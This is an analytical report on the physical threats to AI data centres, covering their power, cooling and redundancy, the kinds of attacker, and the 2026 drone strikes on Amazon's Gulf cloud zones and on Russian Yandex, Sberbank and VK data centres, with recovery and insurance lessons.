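# Physical sabotage of AI data centres: the threats and the defences

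## What an AI data centre depends on, and who might attack it

An AI data centre is a building or campus that uses most of its electricity to run accelerator chips, the processors (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that train and run AI models. Like any data centre, it needs constant power, cooling and network connections. It draws more power than older data centres, and its machines work together more closely. Physical sabotage means deliberately damaging or disrupting the site to stop it from working. Possible attackers range from one angry individual to an air force. Accidents are also relevant because a fire or cooling failure can do the same damage whatever its cause.

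### Power, heat, networks and controls

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage and is converted several times, down to about one volt. According to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a site that needs more than 100 megawatts should connect to the transmission grid, the long-distance network, rather than to the local lines that serve homes and shops. Transformers at the site's substation then lower the voltage. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) describes a common chain of conversions. A transformer lowers the voltage from 35,000 volts to 415 or 480, and the current passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) on its way to the rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. It enters the rack as alternating current at 240 volts. One converter turns it into direct current at 400 volts, and further converters lower that to about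 50 volts and then to the roughly one volt that the chip uses.

Lower voltage means higher current for the same power. In *From Grid to Chip*, a review of the whole power path, Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) calculate that a one-megawatt rack on the conventional 48-volt supply would need about 20,000 amperes. This is why the industry is moving to 800 volts inside the rack.

When the grid fails, the UPS's batteries or flywheels take the load at once. Diesel generators start a few seconds later and power the site for as long as they have fuel. Some newer designs replace the central UPS with small batteries in each rack. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that this could save about 10 percent of the energy that the power-delivery system consumes.

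Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In the densest racks, air cannot carry that heat away fast enough, so liquid runs through plates on the chips themselves. A coolant distribution unit transfers the heat from this liquid to a second loop, which carries it to chillers and cooling towers that release it outdoors. The pumps and chillers also need electricity, and Song and colleagues put cooling at as much as 10 to 20 percent of a site's total consumption. Backup power that ran the chips but not the pumps would only delay a shutdown. Many sites also need water. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the Washington think tank American Security Project, gives figures of about 110 million gallons a year for a medium-sized cooling system and up to 5 million gallons a day for larger facilities.

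Inside the data centre, the network has very fast links between the chips in each rack and other links between the racks, so that thousands of chips can work on one computation. Outside, fibre routes bring in data and users' requests and carry the answers back. In *Data centre security* (2023), the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) tells customers to ask operators whether the site has physically separate communications routes.

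Operational technology (OT) controls all of this equipment. It includes the computers and controllers that run pumps, switchgear, fire suppression and door locks. OT is separate from the servers that do the AI work, and a different team often looks after it. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that attacks on power and cooling controls can deny service just as attacks on the computers can, though they leave OT to a companion project.

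### Spare capacity and its limits

Engineers write N for the number of units a site needs to carry its full load. If that is four generators, an N+1 site has five and a 2N site has eight, in two complete sets. *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026) describes a typical hyperscale site, the kind the largest cloud companies build. It has one more grid transformer than it needs, and its servers are in blocks, each with its own transformer, generator and pair of UPS systems. The Uptime Institute (2021), an industry body that certifies data centres, grades designs in four tiers, from lowest to highest: basic capacity, redundant capacity, concurrently maintainable (staff can service any part without a shutdown) and fault tolerant.

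Suppose a site needs four generators, and each fails to start one time in fifty, independently of the others. If the site has only four, it will have too few working generators about 7.8 percent of the time. If it has a fifth, it will have too few only when two or more fail, which happens about 0.4 percent of the time.

The improvement depends on the failures being independent. If all five generators stand in one hall and there is a one percent chance of a fire there, the fifth generator does not reduce that risk, which is now larger than the risk from separate breakdowns. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure, and designers try to make it rare by putting walls and distance between a spare and the equipment it replaces. A saboteur may try to cause one deliberately, so a failure rate based on ordinary breakdowns can badly understate the danger from an attack. Repair times matter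 too, because a site that has used its spare has no backup until a new unit arrives. Song and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's finding that average lead times for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

Cloud companies apply the same idea to buildings as well as machines. An availability zone is one or more data centres within a cloud region that the provider keeps separate from the region's other zones, so that a failure in one zone does not stop the others. A customer who runs a service in two zones can keep it running after losing a building. A regional blackout or a war can affect every zone at once, so the customer also needs copies in another region, perhaps hundreds of miles away, to guard against those.

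Chips are harder to duplicate than generators. The American Security Project, a think tank, holds that a fully fault-tolerant AI site would duplicate everything, including the AI hardware. Half of the operator's accelerators would then sit idle, at a time when the think tank says demand for AI computing exceeds supply. An operator that lost a hall of chips would therefore probably have to move the work to another hall that is already in use.

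### Why training and inference fail differently

Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Both can run in the same building on the same type of chip, but losing the building harms them in different ways.

In the usual method of training, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, exchange results, adjust the model and begin the next step together. Because no chip can go ahead without the others, the whole run stops when one fails, and every chip reloads the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. That state includes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training algorithm's working values and a record of how far the run had got through the data.

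In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), most of them engineers at Meta, report that a failure stopped training every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Recovery took up to 10 minutes, which left 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44 percent. Their method splits the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each holding a full copy of the model. When a GPU or server fails, only its group drops out, and the others keep training. This cut the recovery time to about 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80 percent.

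Their design may also be relevant to sabotage. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs does not fit in one building, and Salpekar and colleagues keep each group inside a single building because messages between buildings take about thirty times as long as messages within a rack. In principle, if one building went offline, the groups in the others could keep training. But the everyday failures that the scheme handles are small. In an earlier run on about 32,000 GPUs, the same team counted nearly 680 unexpected interruptions, of which faulty GPU memory caused 155 and system cooling only two. Good performance against such failures is weak evidence of how the scheme would cope with the loss of a hall, particularly if the buildings share a substation or a water supply.

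When a data centre is destroyed, the amount of training work lost depends on where the checkpoints are stored. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Suppose a run like this saves a checkpoint every hour, and a fire destroys the building at the end of day 60. By then, the run would have used 60 × 24 × 9,600, or about 13.8 million, GPU-hours.

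If the operator sends every checkpoint straight to another site, it loses only the work done since the last copy arrived. If copying were instant, the loss would be at most one hour's work on 9,600 chips, or 9,600 GPU-hours, and half that on average. For G chips, a saving interval of Δ hours and a transfer time of τ hours, the loss is between Gτ and G(Δ + τ). A fifteen-minute transfer therefore raises the worst case to 12,000 GPU-hours, which is still less than a thousandth of the work done.

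If the only copies were in the building, the operator loses all 13.8 million GPU-hours, however often it saved. ByteDance's system saves at every step and slows training by less than 0.9 percent. That protects a run well against a broken server, but copies must be kept far enough away to survive a fire. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a quick copy on the server's own drive, followed by a second copy to durable shared storage while training continues. Salpekar and colleagues likewise write to "remote" storage every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour. "Remote" here means away from the GPU server, so the storage may still be on the same campus.

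An off-site checkpoint saves the work, but the operator still has no machines to continue it on. The training run can resume only when the operator finds a comparable cluster, and the weeks of waiting may well be a bigger loss than the hour of training done since the last checkpoint.

Inference loses much less when a server fails, because another server can load the same finished weights and answer requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the restart of a failed generation server at under 60 seconds. A gateway can also send users' requests to a different building or country if the weights are already there and spare chips are available to run them. Spare chips are the harder condition to meet. The American Security Project puts overall data-centre availability at 1 percent. Song and colleagues add that some work cannot move because the delay would be too long or because privacy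 rules tie the data to a place.

An hour's interruption, however, hurts inference more than training. Song and colleagues report estimates that pre-training and other interruptible jobs are worth less than a tenth as much per unit of electricity as on-demand services with guaranteed availability. A short power cut therefore mainly affects a model's users, while the destruction of a building, with its chips and perhaps its checkpoints, can set back its developers by months.

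### Sabotage and theft

Much of the writing on AI data-centre security is about the theft of model weights rather than sabotage. Weights are a file that a thief can copy while the site keeps running, and the owner may never find out. Sabotage doesn't involve taking anything, and the owner usually notices it. In its 2023 guidance, NPSA judged attempts to disrupt a data centre less likely than attempts to acquire or degrade its data. That was a reasonable view of Britain in peacetime, and the military strikes of 2026 do not refute it, but it can't be relied on for a country at war.

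The distinction matters because the two defences can conflict. A checkpoint contains the weights, so each off-site copy that protects against fire also gives a thief another target. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security sites may limit the rate at which data can leave, which slows bulk theft. The same limit would slow legitimate backups and raise τ in the sum above. An operator who wants both protections has to encrypt the copies, guard the second site as carefully as the first, and set the limit high enough for checkpoints to leave.

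### The attackers, in order of means

A lone attacker is limited to what one person can buy, carry and learn. That is enough to start a fire or cause damage at the edge of a site, and perhaps to cause a local outage, but probably not to get past guards and several locked doors into a data hall. A site with working spares should also survive the loss of any one piece of equipment. But lone attackers are hard to detect beforehand because they need not tell anyone their plans.

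A small group can plan, share skills and attack more than one place at once, which N+1 redundancy does not cover. It can also cause disruption without entering the site by damaging utilities shared with neighbours, although this may affect homes and hospitals more than the data centre. The American Security Project states, citing *Wired*, that protesters and anti-AI groups have already used homemade explosives against data-centre equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*, also drawing on *Wired*, describes leaked documents in which American agencies assess the risk of such violence. Critics object that the "anti-tech extremist" category could expose peaceful opponents of data centres to surveillance and prosecution. Including them would also be bad for security, because a watch list full of peaceful opponents is of little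 use for finding an attacker.

Insiders may have no more money than the lone individual, but they have access. NPSA defines an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access to an organisation's assets for unauthorised purposes. This covers contractors, suppliers and customers as well as employees. An insider is already past the fence, knows the routine, and may be able to stop equipment with an ordinary command. With the right permissions, an insider could in principle also reach the backups. The useful defences limit what any one person can do alone: requiring two people for dangerous operations, ending access when the job ends, and keeping off-site copies that nobody at the main site can delete. The American Security Project points out that no US federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre.

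A state proxy is a person or group, such as a hired criminal, a sympathiser or a hacking crew, that acts for a government while the government avoids open involvement. State backing adds money, patience and intelligence about the target, so a proxy can prepare for years, recruit an insider, or combine a cyber intrusion with physical damage. The American Security Project describes the case of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. US officials reported in 2024 that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The targets were utilities rather than AI data centres, and having access to a network is different from disrupting it. But an AI data centre depends on such utilities, and its owner has no authority over their security.

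Estimates of how often any of these people try are largely guesswork. The American Security Project thinks physical attacks inside the United States are more likely to come from Americans than from foreign states. It also relays a view, attributed to security firms, that rival countries are the most likely culprits when someone gets into a data centre without permission. Both may be true, since the first claim is about attacks and the second covers intrusions of every kind, including spying. However, security firms have a commercial interest in this view, and the think tank concedes that most intrusions never become public because there is no duty to report them.

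Unlike the other attackers, armed forces can destroy whole buildings from a great distance, strike several sites in one night, and come back after the repairs. Fences, guards and staff vetting do almost nothing against a missile or a long-range drone, and a private company cannot run its own air defence. Iranian drones have hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and Ukrainian drones have hit Yandex's in Russia. Writing after these attacks, Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centres are hard to defend because they are large and fixed in place, and hard to replace because they take so much money and labour to build. The owner can still choose the country with care, spread the work over distant regions and keep copies out of range.

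## Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. By 2 March Iranian drones had damaged two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Amazon ran several availability zones in each country so that customers could keep operating if one zone failed. In September it told customers that anything they had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones, could not be recovered.

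### From March to September

The fullest record is the public status log that AWS (2026) has kept since the first hour of the disruption. At about 4.30 pm UAE time on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of the three UAE zones and started a fire. The fire service cut the power, including the generators, while it worked. The other two zones kept running. At about ten the next morning, Amazon opened an investigation in Bahrain and, three minutes later, began investigating new failures in the UAE, which it soon traced to a power loss in a second zone. Amazon later confirmed that drones had struck two of its UAE facilities directly and that another had come down near a Bahrain facility and damaged it.

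Other accounts place the strikes closer together. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, puts all three on the morning of 1 March, with the two in the UAE before sunrise. The error may come from Amazon's use of Pacific time, in which the first strike was at 4.30 in the morning. The difference matters when drawing lessons about backups, because customers in the UAE had about seventeen and a half hours between the first loss and the second.

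Around the beginning of April, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Apple and other American technology companies in the region. A strike hit an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Amazon would not comment on any specific strike. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* reports that the IRGC claimed an attack on an Amazon building, and that Bahrain's Interior Ministry reported a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack. Amazon has since confirmed that it lost a second Bahrain zone in April, but did not give the day or cause. The loss was probably part of the same event as the reported strike. It took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline, according to Help Net Security's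 *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

The evidence for the third attack on Bahrain is weaker. Washington and Tehran agreed a ceasefire on 17 June, but Tom's Hardware reports that it collapsed in July after an alleged Iranian attack on three ships. On 21 July the IRGC announced that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. According to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), the IRGC said it was responding to an American strike on a nuclear power plant that Iran was building at Darkhovin. Aaj TV's *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) says that nobody could verify the claim independently, and Amazon did not confirm it on its status page. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so customers would have noticed no change in service either way.

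The IRGC's claim alone does not confirm the July strike. In April the IRGC said it had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and the Dubai Media Office called the report false, according to China Daily (2026). That denial is weak evidence on its own, because a government under attack has reasons to deny damage. The July claim may be true, and Amazon's later statement neither supports nor contradicts it.

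Amazon's estimate of the repair time kept growing. On 1 March it expected power to return within hours, and on 2 March it estimated at least a day. On 30 April it warned that restoring normal operations in either the UAE or Bahrain would take several months. On 15 September it announced the permanent losses and promised an update on the UAE in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027. In mid-November its status page still listed both regions as disrupted.

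### Two UAE zones or three

Accounts differ on whether two or three zones in the UAE were affected. Drones struck facilities in two, which Amazon labels mec1-az2 and mec1-az3. In March Amazon said the third, mec1-az1, was operating normally, apart from some services that were impaired because they depended on the other two. In September it included mec1-az1 among the "affected" zones whose resources it was still trying to recover. ServerNews' *Иран всё-таки «добил» облако AWS в Бахрейне*, a Russian trade report, calls it only partly affected. Nothing in Amazon's log indicates physical damage there.

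So the strikes hit two UAE zones, disrupted all three and caused a permanent loss of data in one.

| Zone | What happened | Position on 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, mec1-az2 | Direct hit and fire, 1 March | Data held only here is unrecoverable |
| UAE, mec1-az3 | Direct hit, 2 March | Recovery work continues |
| UAE, mec1-az1 | Faults through dependence on the other two | Recovery work continues |
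| Bahrain, first zone | Damage from a nearby strike, 2 March | Data held only in Bahrain is unrecoverable |
| Bahrain, second zone | Disruption in April | Data held only in Bahrain is unrecoverable |

### Structure, power and water

Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires. It did not say which sites suffered which kinds of harm.

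A power failure stops the service at once but usually leaves the data intact, because drives keep their contents without electricity. If the power failure had been the only problem, Amazon could have waited for the fire service's permission, restored power and recovered most of the data. Its first updates suggested that it expected to do this. Spare generators couldn't help in the meantime because firefighters had shut them off along with the grid supply. N+1 redundancy provides a spare in case a generator fails to start, so it doesn't help when none of the generators are allowed to run.

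Structural damage slows every other repair. Amazon wrote that it had to repair buildings, cooling and power systems, coordinate with the authorities and make sure its staff could work safely. Waiting for a replacement transformer can add months, and in a war repair crews also have to consider the risk of further drone strikes.

Water can ruin servers and drives that the blast and fire did not reach. Some suppression systems cause less of this damage than others, but a fire crew at a burning building has little choice but to use water.

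Amazon has not explained what destroyed the data in mec1-az2. Power loss alone probably didn't destroy it, because the zone mec1-az3 also lost power and Amazon was still trying to recover customers' data there in September. Physical damage to the storage equipment from impact, fire or water seems more likely.

### Why zones built for independent failures went down together

The zones worked as intended on 1 March. S3, Amazon's main storage service, keeps customers' files available across a region even if one zone is lost completely, and it continued to operate normally. Amazon also reported that customers running their applications across several zones were unaffected.

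The loss of the first zone also put strain on the other two, even though they were in separate buildings with separate power. Customers who had lost servers wanted replacements in the remaining zones, and Amazon warned that some types of machine would be slow to obtain. Certain networking commands failed across the whole region because they still relied on the zone that was down.

After the second strike, the damage exceeded what Amazon had designed the region to withstand. Many systems that keep three copies of a record need two of them to agree before accepting a change, so they can work with one copy missing but not with two. Amazon has not published a full technical account of the failure, but its effects fit this pattern. Requests to S3 and to DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on, failed at high rates. Nobody could start a new server anywhere in the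 region, even in the zone that no drone had hit. The web console and command-line tools that customers use to manage their systems also stopped working properly, just when customers needed them to move their systems out of the region.

A short calculation shows why this kind of failure deserves more attention than it tends to get. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and that the failures are independent. With p = 0.01, the chance that two or more fail in the same year is

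3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.03 percent,

or about once in 3,400 years. Now add a 0.5 percent yearly chance of an attack that disables several zones together. That is once in 200 years, which makes it about 17 times as likely as the coincidence.

Both inputs are made up for illustration, but the attack remains the larger danger unless its yearly chance is below 0.03 percent, and it would take a lot of confidence to put it that low in the Gulf. More reliable equipment would hardly change the total. If Amazon halved each zone's failure rate, the chance of a coincidence would fall by three-quarters, to about 0.0075 percent, but the combined risk would fall only from 0.53 percent to 0.51 percent.

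If anything, the calculation overstates the chance of separate failures disabling two zones at once, because two failures in the same year only matter if they overlap. If repairs take a week, the chance of an overlap is closer to 0.001 percent, and an attack is more than 400 times as likely as an overlap. Longer repairs narrow that gap, because a second zone is more likely to fail while the first is still down if the first stays down for months. This seems to have happened in Bahrain, where the second zone failed about a month after the first and the region could not run on what remained.

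The word "campaign" also fits better than "accident" because an attacker who has chosen Amazon as a target has the same reason to hit the second zone as the first. A fire in one zone doesn't make a fire in the next much more likely if the zones are far enough apart, but a long-range drone can easily cover that distance. The IRGC was open about choosing its targets by their owner. According to the trade magazine Capacity, the IRGC published a list of 18 companies that it accused of helping to plan and monitor targets for American strikes.

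On 2 March, Bahrain's first zone began failing within minutes of the UAE's second. UAE customers with backups in Bahrain were therefore at risk of losing both copies, even though keeping data in two regions and two countries would satisfy most checklists. Suppose the UAE region has a 0.5 percent chance of being lost each year, and an attack on the UAE carries an even chance of an attack on Bahrain. The yearly chance of losing both is then about 0.25 percent. If the backup is instead in Europe, with its own independent 0.5 percent chance of loss, the chance of losing both is roughly 0.003 percent, nearly a hundred times lower. Amazon advised customers on 2 March to recover into other regions, "ideally in Europe", and its later updates added the United States and Asia Pacific.

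### Who recovered, and how

Amazon has reported that most of its customers in the UAE re-established their operations in other regions, and that most in Bahrain had moved before the second zone failed in April. This is the company's own account of its outage, and it gives no figures, so "most" could cover a wide range. There is little public evidence about individual customers. *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, in The Times of Israel, cites a Reuters source familiar with the situation who said the outages affected some banking operations, but it does not name the banks.

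Judging by the log, customers who already ran across several UAE zones withstood the first strike but not the second. Customers with recent backups in a distant region could restart there without waiting for Amazon to repair anything, losing only what had changed since the last backup.

A third group had no distant backup but copied their data out in time. Amazon gave priority to restoring the tools they needed to do this. By 3 March customers could store new files in S3 in the UAE region and read them back. Files from before the attack were harder to reach, because full access to them depended on the damaged equipment. Amazon's engineers could use new software to run S3 without the buildings that were offline, but this couldn't recover data stored only in those buildings.

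Customers in Bahrain had longer to copy their data elsewhere. Amazon began urging them to do so on 2 March, while most of the region still worked, and they had until the April strike. Amazon offered customers who had not moved their data by then help with their backups or, if they had none, "alternative solutions" for the effects of the missing data. That wording suggests that some of them had to rebuild records or do without them.

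Some companies whose own services run on Amazon's gave their customers the same advice. Aiven, which runs databases for other businesses, stopped creating new services in the UAE region, offered users the option of moving their work elsewhere and recommended that they take it. Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) advised customers with failing clusters to restore them from remote backups, ideally in Europe. These notices show that customers could move their work out of the region, but not how many did.

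Customers had several possible reasons for keeping everything in one region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that remote copies cost money and that customers are responsible for making them. Rules that require data to stay in a particular country may also limit where a copy can go, and Amazon told customers to take such requirements into account. Amazon's early guidance may also have kept some customers in the region. After the first strike, it suggested restoring from backups into either an unaffected zone or another region. Later that day it recommended that customers who could do so consider other regions, but it still offered the other UAE zones as an alternative until a second zone failed. Moving to another zone on 1 March would have been reasonable in an ordinary power cut, but by the following morning customers who had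 done so had to move again, with many of the tools broken.

### What is known about AI at the sites

These were general cloud data centres that also offered AI services. Public evidence does not show that they were AI data centres, meaning buildings that exist mainly to run accelerator chips. Amazon's log lists disruptions in both countries to two of the AI services: Bedrock, which customers use to send requests to finished models, and SageMaker, which they use to build, train and run their own.

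That shows that the strikes interrupted AI services, but not how many accelerators the sites held or whether anyone was training a large model there. No report describes the loss of a major training run. A customer who used a well-known model through Bedrock could presumably switch to the same model in another region. A company that had trained its own model in SageMaker, and kept the weights and training data only in Bahrain, would have lost them like any other files.

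The attackers' interest in AI is just as hard to determine. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports analysts' view that the strikes signalled a new kind of war and links it to AI's growing strategic role. The IRGC's accusation that the 18 companies helped with military targeting partly fits that reading, but an accusation from one side of a war is poor evidence of what was running in a particular building. Iran may also simply have wanted to damage a large American company within range.

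### The threat to Stargate and the UAE's change of plan

ServerNews mentions that Iran also threatened to strike Stargate UAE, a planned AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, while it was under construction. The article gives neither the date nor the wording of the threat, so the evidence for it is thin. Stargate UAE is part of a larger campus that the UAE and the United States announced in May 2025. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), the official announcement, gave 2026 as the expected opening date for a first cluster of 200 megawatts. Iran's threat against American technology firms, at least, looks serious in hindsight, because a strike on Amazon reportedly followed within a day.

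OpenAI's commitment to the campus looks less firm than it did. It was due to take a fifth of the 5-gigawatt complex, but well over a year later nobody had signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The war is an obvious possible reason, but large leases also stall over price, financing and chip supply, and the report does not establish the cause.

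In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project after the attacks. According to a summary in The Times of Israel, the UAE was considering dispersing the facilities and using underground and blast-resistant construction. Tom's Hardware mentions drone defences near the sites as another possibility.

Dispersal limits how much one strike can destroy. If the operator splits a gigawatt evenly between five sites and loses two, it still has 600 megawatts. Dispersal does much less to reduce the chance of an attack, since all five sites would be in the same country and within reach of the same drones. It also has a drawback particular to AI, because slow links between buildings hold up training and, to a lesser extent, inference. The grouped method that Salpekar and colleagues tested eases the delays in training.

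Putting a data centre underground protects the chips and stored data better than it protects continuous service, because the site still needs power and cooling from outside. Tom's Hardware expects building underground to make an already expensive project even more expensive. Hardening ordinary buildings is cheaper. In The Nightly's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, a *Washington Post* report, Integrated Security Systems, a firm that sells blast-proof panels, estimates that measures such as perimeter walls or protection for servers would add about 5 to 7 percent to a data centre's cost. The firm has a commercial interest in promoting these measures, and its estimate doesn't cover how well a hardened building would withstand a direct hit.

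Whether hardening is worth its 6 percent cost depends mostly on the chance of an attack. At 0.5 percent a year, a site has about a 7 percent chance of at least one attack over fifteen years. If an attack would destroy an unprotected site, hardening has to prevent more than four-fifths of the damage to pay for itself. At 2 percent a year, the fifteen-year chance is 26 percent, and preventing a quarter of the damage is enough. Including lost business would strengthen the case for hardening at both rates.

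None of this seems likely to make the UAE give up its AI strategy. The analyst Sebastian Sons told the German broadcaster DW that the country had invested too much in it to change direction. That explains why the UAE would pay for bunkers, but it's a weaker reason for a foreign tenant to do so, since the tenant can still build somewhere else.

### War-risk insurance

A tenant or its lenders will also ask who pays if a missile hits the building. Standard commercial property policies generally exclude war, so an owner who wants protection has to buy separate war-risk or political-violence cover. Insurers exclude war for much the same reason that the availability zones failed: it can damage many buildings at once. Ordinary insurance works because only a few buildings in a large pool burn down in any one year, and the premiums from the rest pay for them. A war can leave an insurer with many claims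 and too few unaffected customers to fund them.

If the yearly chance of attack is 0.5 percent, as assumed earlier, and every attack is a total loss, the expected claim is $5 million a year for each $1 billion of insured value. The premium must be higher to cover expenses and the capital that the insurer has to hold against several losses in the same week. Chips raise the premium further because an AI data centre holds so much expensive equipment in one place. War policies also commonly let the insurer raise the price or cancel at short notice when the danger increases. An owner who waits until after the first strike to buy cover may find it unaffordable or unavailable.

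Insurance can still make a project possible, because a lender may accept a risk that an insurer has agreed to cover. It helps the operator's customers much less. Amazon suspended the relevant billing in both regions, so customers avoided some charges for services they couldn't use, but neither a refund nor an insurance payment would restore files that existed only in Bahrain.

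## Ukrainian strikes on Russian AI data centres, 2026

Over eleven days in October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit five data centres in Russia. Three belonged to Yandex, which runs the country's most popular search engine, one to Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and one to VK, which owns the social network VKontakte. Yandex and Sberbank are also Russia's leading AI developers, and two of the Yandex sites housed the supercomputers it uses to train its models. By the end of the month, Yandex had restored access to its services and said that the supercomputers had survived, though no independent source has confirmed that they did.

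### Strikes by both sides

Russia and Ukraine had spent much of 2026 attacking each other's refineries, power stations, ports and online retailers' warehouses. Earlier in the year, Ukraine had also hit at least one data centre, in Russian-held Prymorsk, according to Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders’ Data Center and Airbase* (2026).

Russia began the autumn's attacks on data centres. From 23 September it damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), from the Russian trade site CNews, lists, among others, attacks on De Novo, New-Telco and United DC in September and on a bank's data centre in Kyiv in early October. For each of these four, it repeats the Russian defence ministry's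 claim that Ukraine's armed forces or security services used the site. Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* reports that one attack briefly left 100,000 households without internet. On the day of the first strike on Yandex, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that Russia kept hitting Ukrainian data centres and that Ukraine always responded "in mirror-like fashion".

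Kommersant's *В наших стойках выбыло* (2026) gives the dates and power ratings of the three Yandex sites. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, is the source for the Sberbank strike. Nakanune.ru's *ВСУ повредили в Ленинградской области ЦОД группы "ВКонтакте"* (2026) quotes the regional governor on the damage at VK.

| Date | Site | Owner | Power rating | Reported effect |
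|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Yandex | About 12 MW | Fire; whole site out of action |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | 63 MW | Several modules disabled |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | About 40 MW | All operations halted |
| 14 October | Balakovo | Sberbank | Not stated | Attack confirmed; services normal |
| 18 October | Leningrad region | VK | Not stated | Damage to transformers and a storage building; services normal |

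VK's claim of normal service is doubtful. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike VK data center in Russia’s Leningrad region* (2026) cites the monitoring group NetBlocks, which measured VK's network connectivity at 56 percent of its usual level after the attack. Thousands of users also reported faults. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that made the drones, says they did serious damage, but it has an interest in saying so.

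TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) adds a facility linked to Russia's Federal Tax Service to the October list, but gives no date for it. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026) also counts six, but describes them as six of the 12 large data centres owned by Yandex, VK and Sberbank. It names only five regions, so its count may mistakenly include the tax service's site. Russia continued its own attacks, and on 2 December its drones hit a data centre in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

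No reliable total exists for the year. Operators have confirmed attacks or damage at nine sites: three of Amazon's in the Gulf, the five in the table, and one in Kyiv belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. Adding the other seven Ukrainian companies, Prymorsk, Dnipro, the tax service and Amazon's second Bahrain zone brings the number to about twenty. This count assumes that each company was in a separate building, but hosting companies often share buildings. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, expects people to remember 2026 as the year drone strikes on data centres first became commonplace.

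### How Yandex's services failed and recovered

Yandex sells cloud services in availability zones, as Amazon does. The strike on Sasovo left one zone completely unavailable, and Yandex told customers to move their work to the others, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. Yandex also restricted the creation of new virtual machines and databases. As in the UAE, moving to a neighbouring zone helped only until the next strike. Drones hit Kaluga the next day and Vladimir two days later, and by then Yandex was calling its remaining cloud resources unstable and advising customers to use other recovery plans.

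A source familiar with Yandex's systems told the news site The Bell that the company could lose one data centre without critical consequences, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services. The effects of the strikes roughly fit that description. After the third strike, taxi bookings and banking failed for users in many parts of Russia and in Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to the Russian news outlet Astra, cited in an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News.

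The strikes did not cause every fault that week. CNews' *Украинскими БПЛА атакован второй дата-центр «Яндекса»* (2026) reports that Curator, a company that protects websites from floods of hostile traffic, had its own technical failure on 8 October. Its customers include large banks and news outlets, so attributing every site outage that day to the drones would overstate their effect.

Yandex arranged for three other cloud providers, Selectel, K2 Cloud and VK Cloud, to take on its customers' data and services quickly. A week later drones hit VK's data centre too. On 29 October, in its quarterly results, Yandex announced that it had restored access to all services, though its engineers were still restoring some features. Kommersant's *«Яндекс» отозвал прежние прогнозы по выручке и EBITDA после атак на дата-центры* (2026) reports that the company withdrew its revenue and earnings forecasts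 for the year. But it did not plan to raise capital spending in 2026, because it had already invested in reserve capacity, according to 72news.ru's *Яндекс объявил финансовые результаты за III квартал 2026 года* (2026).

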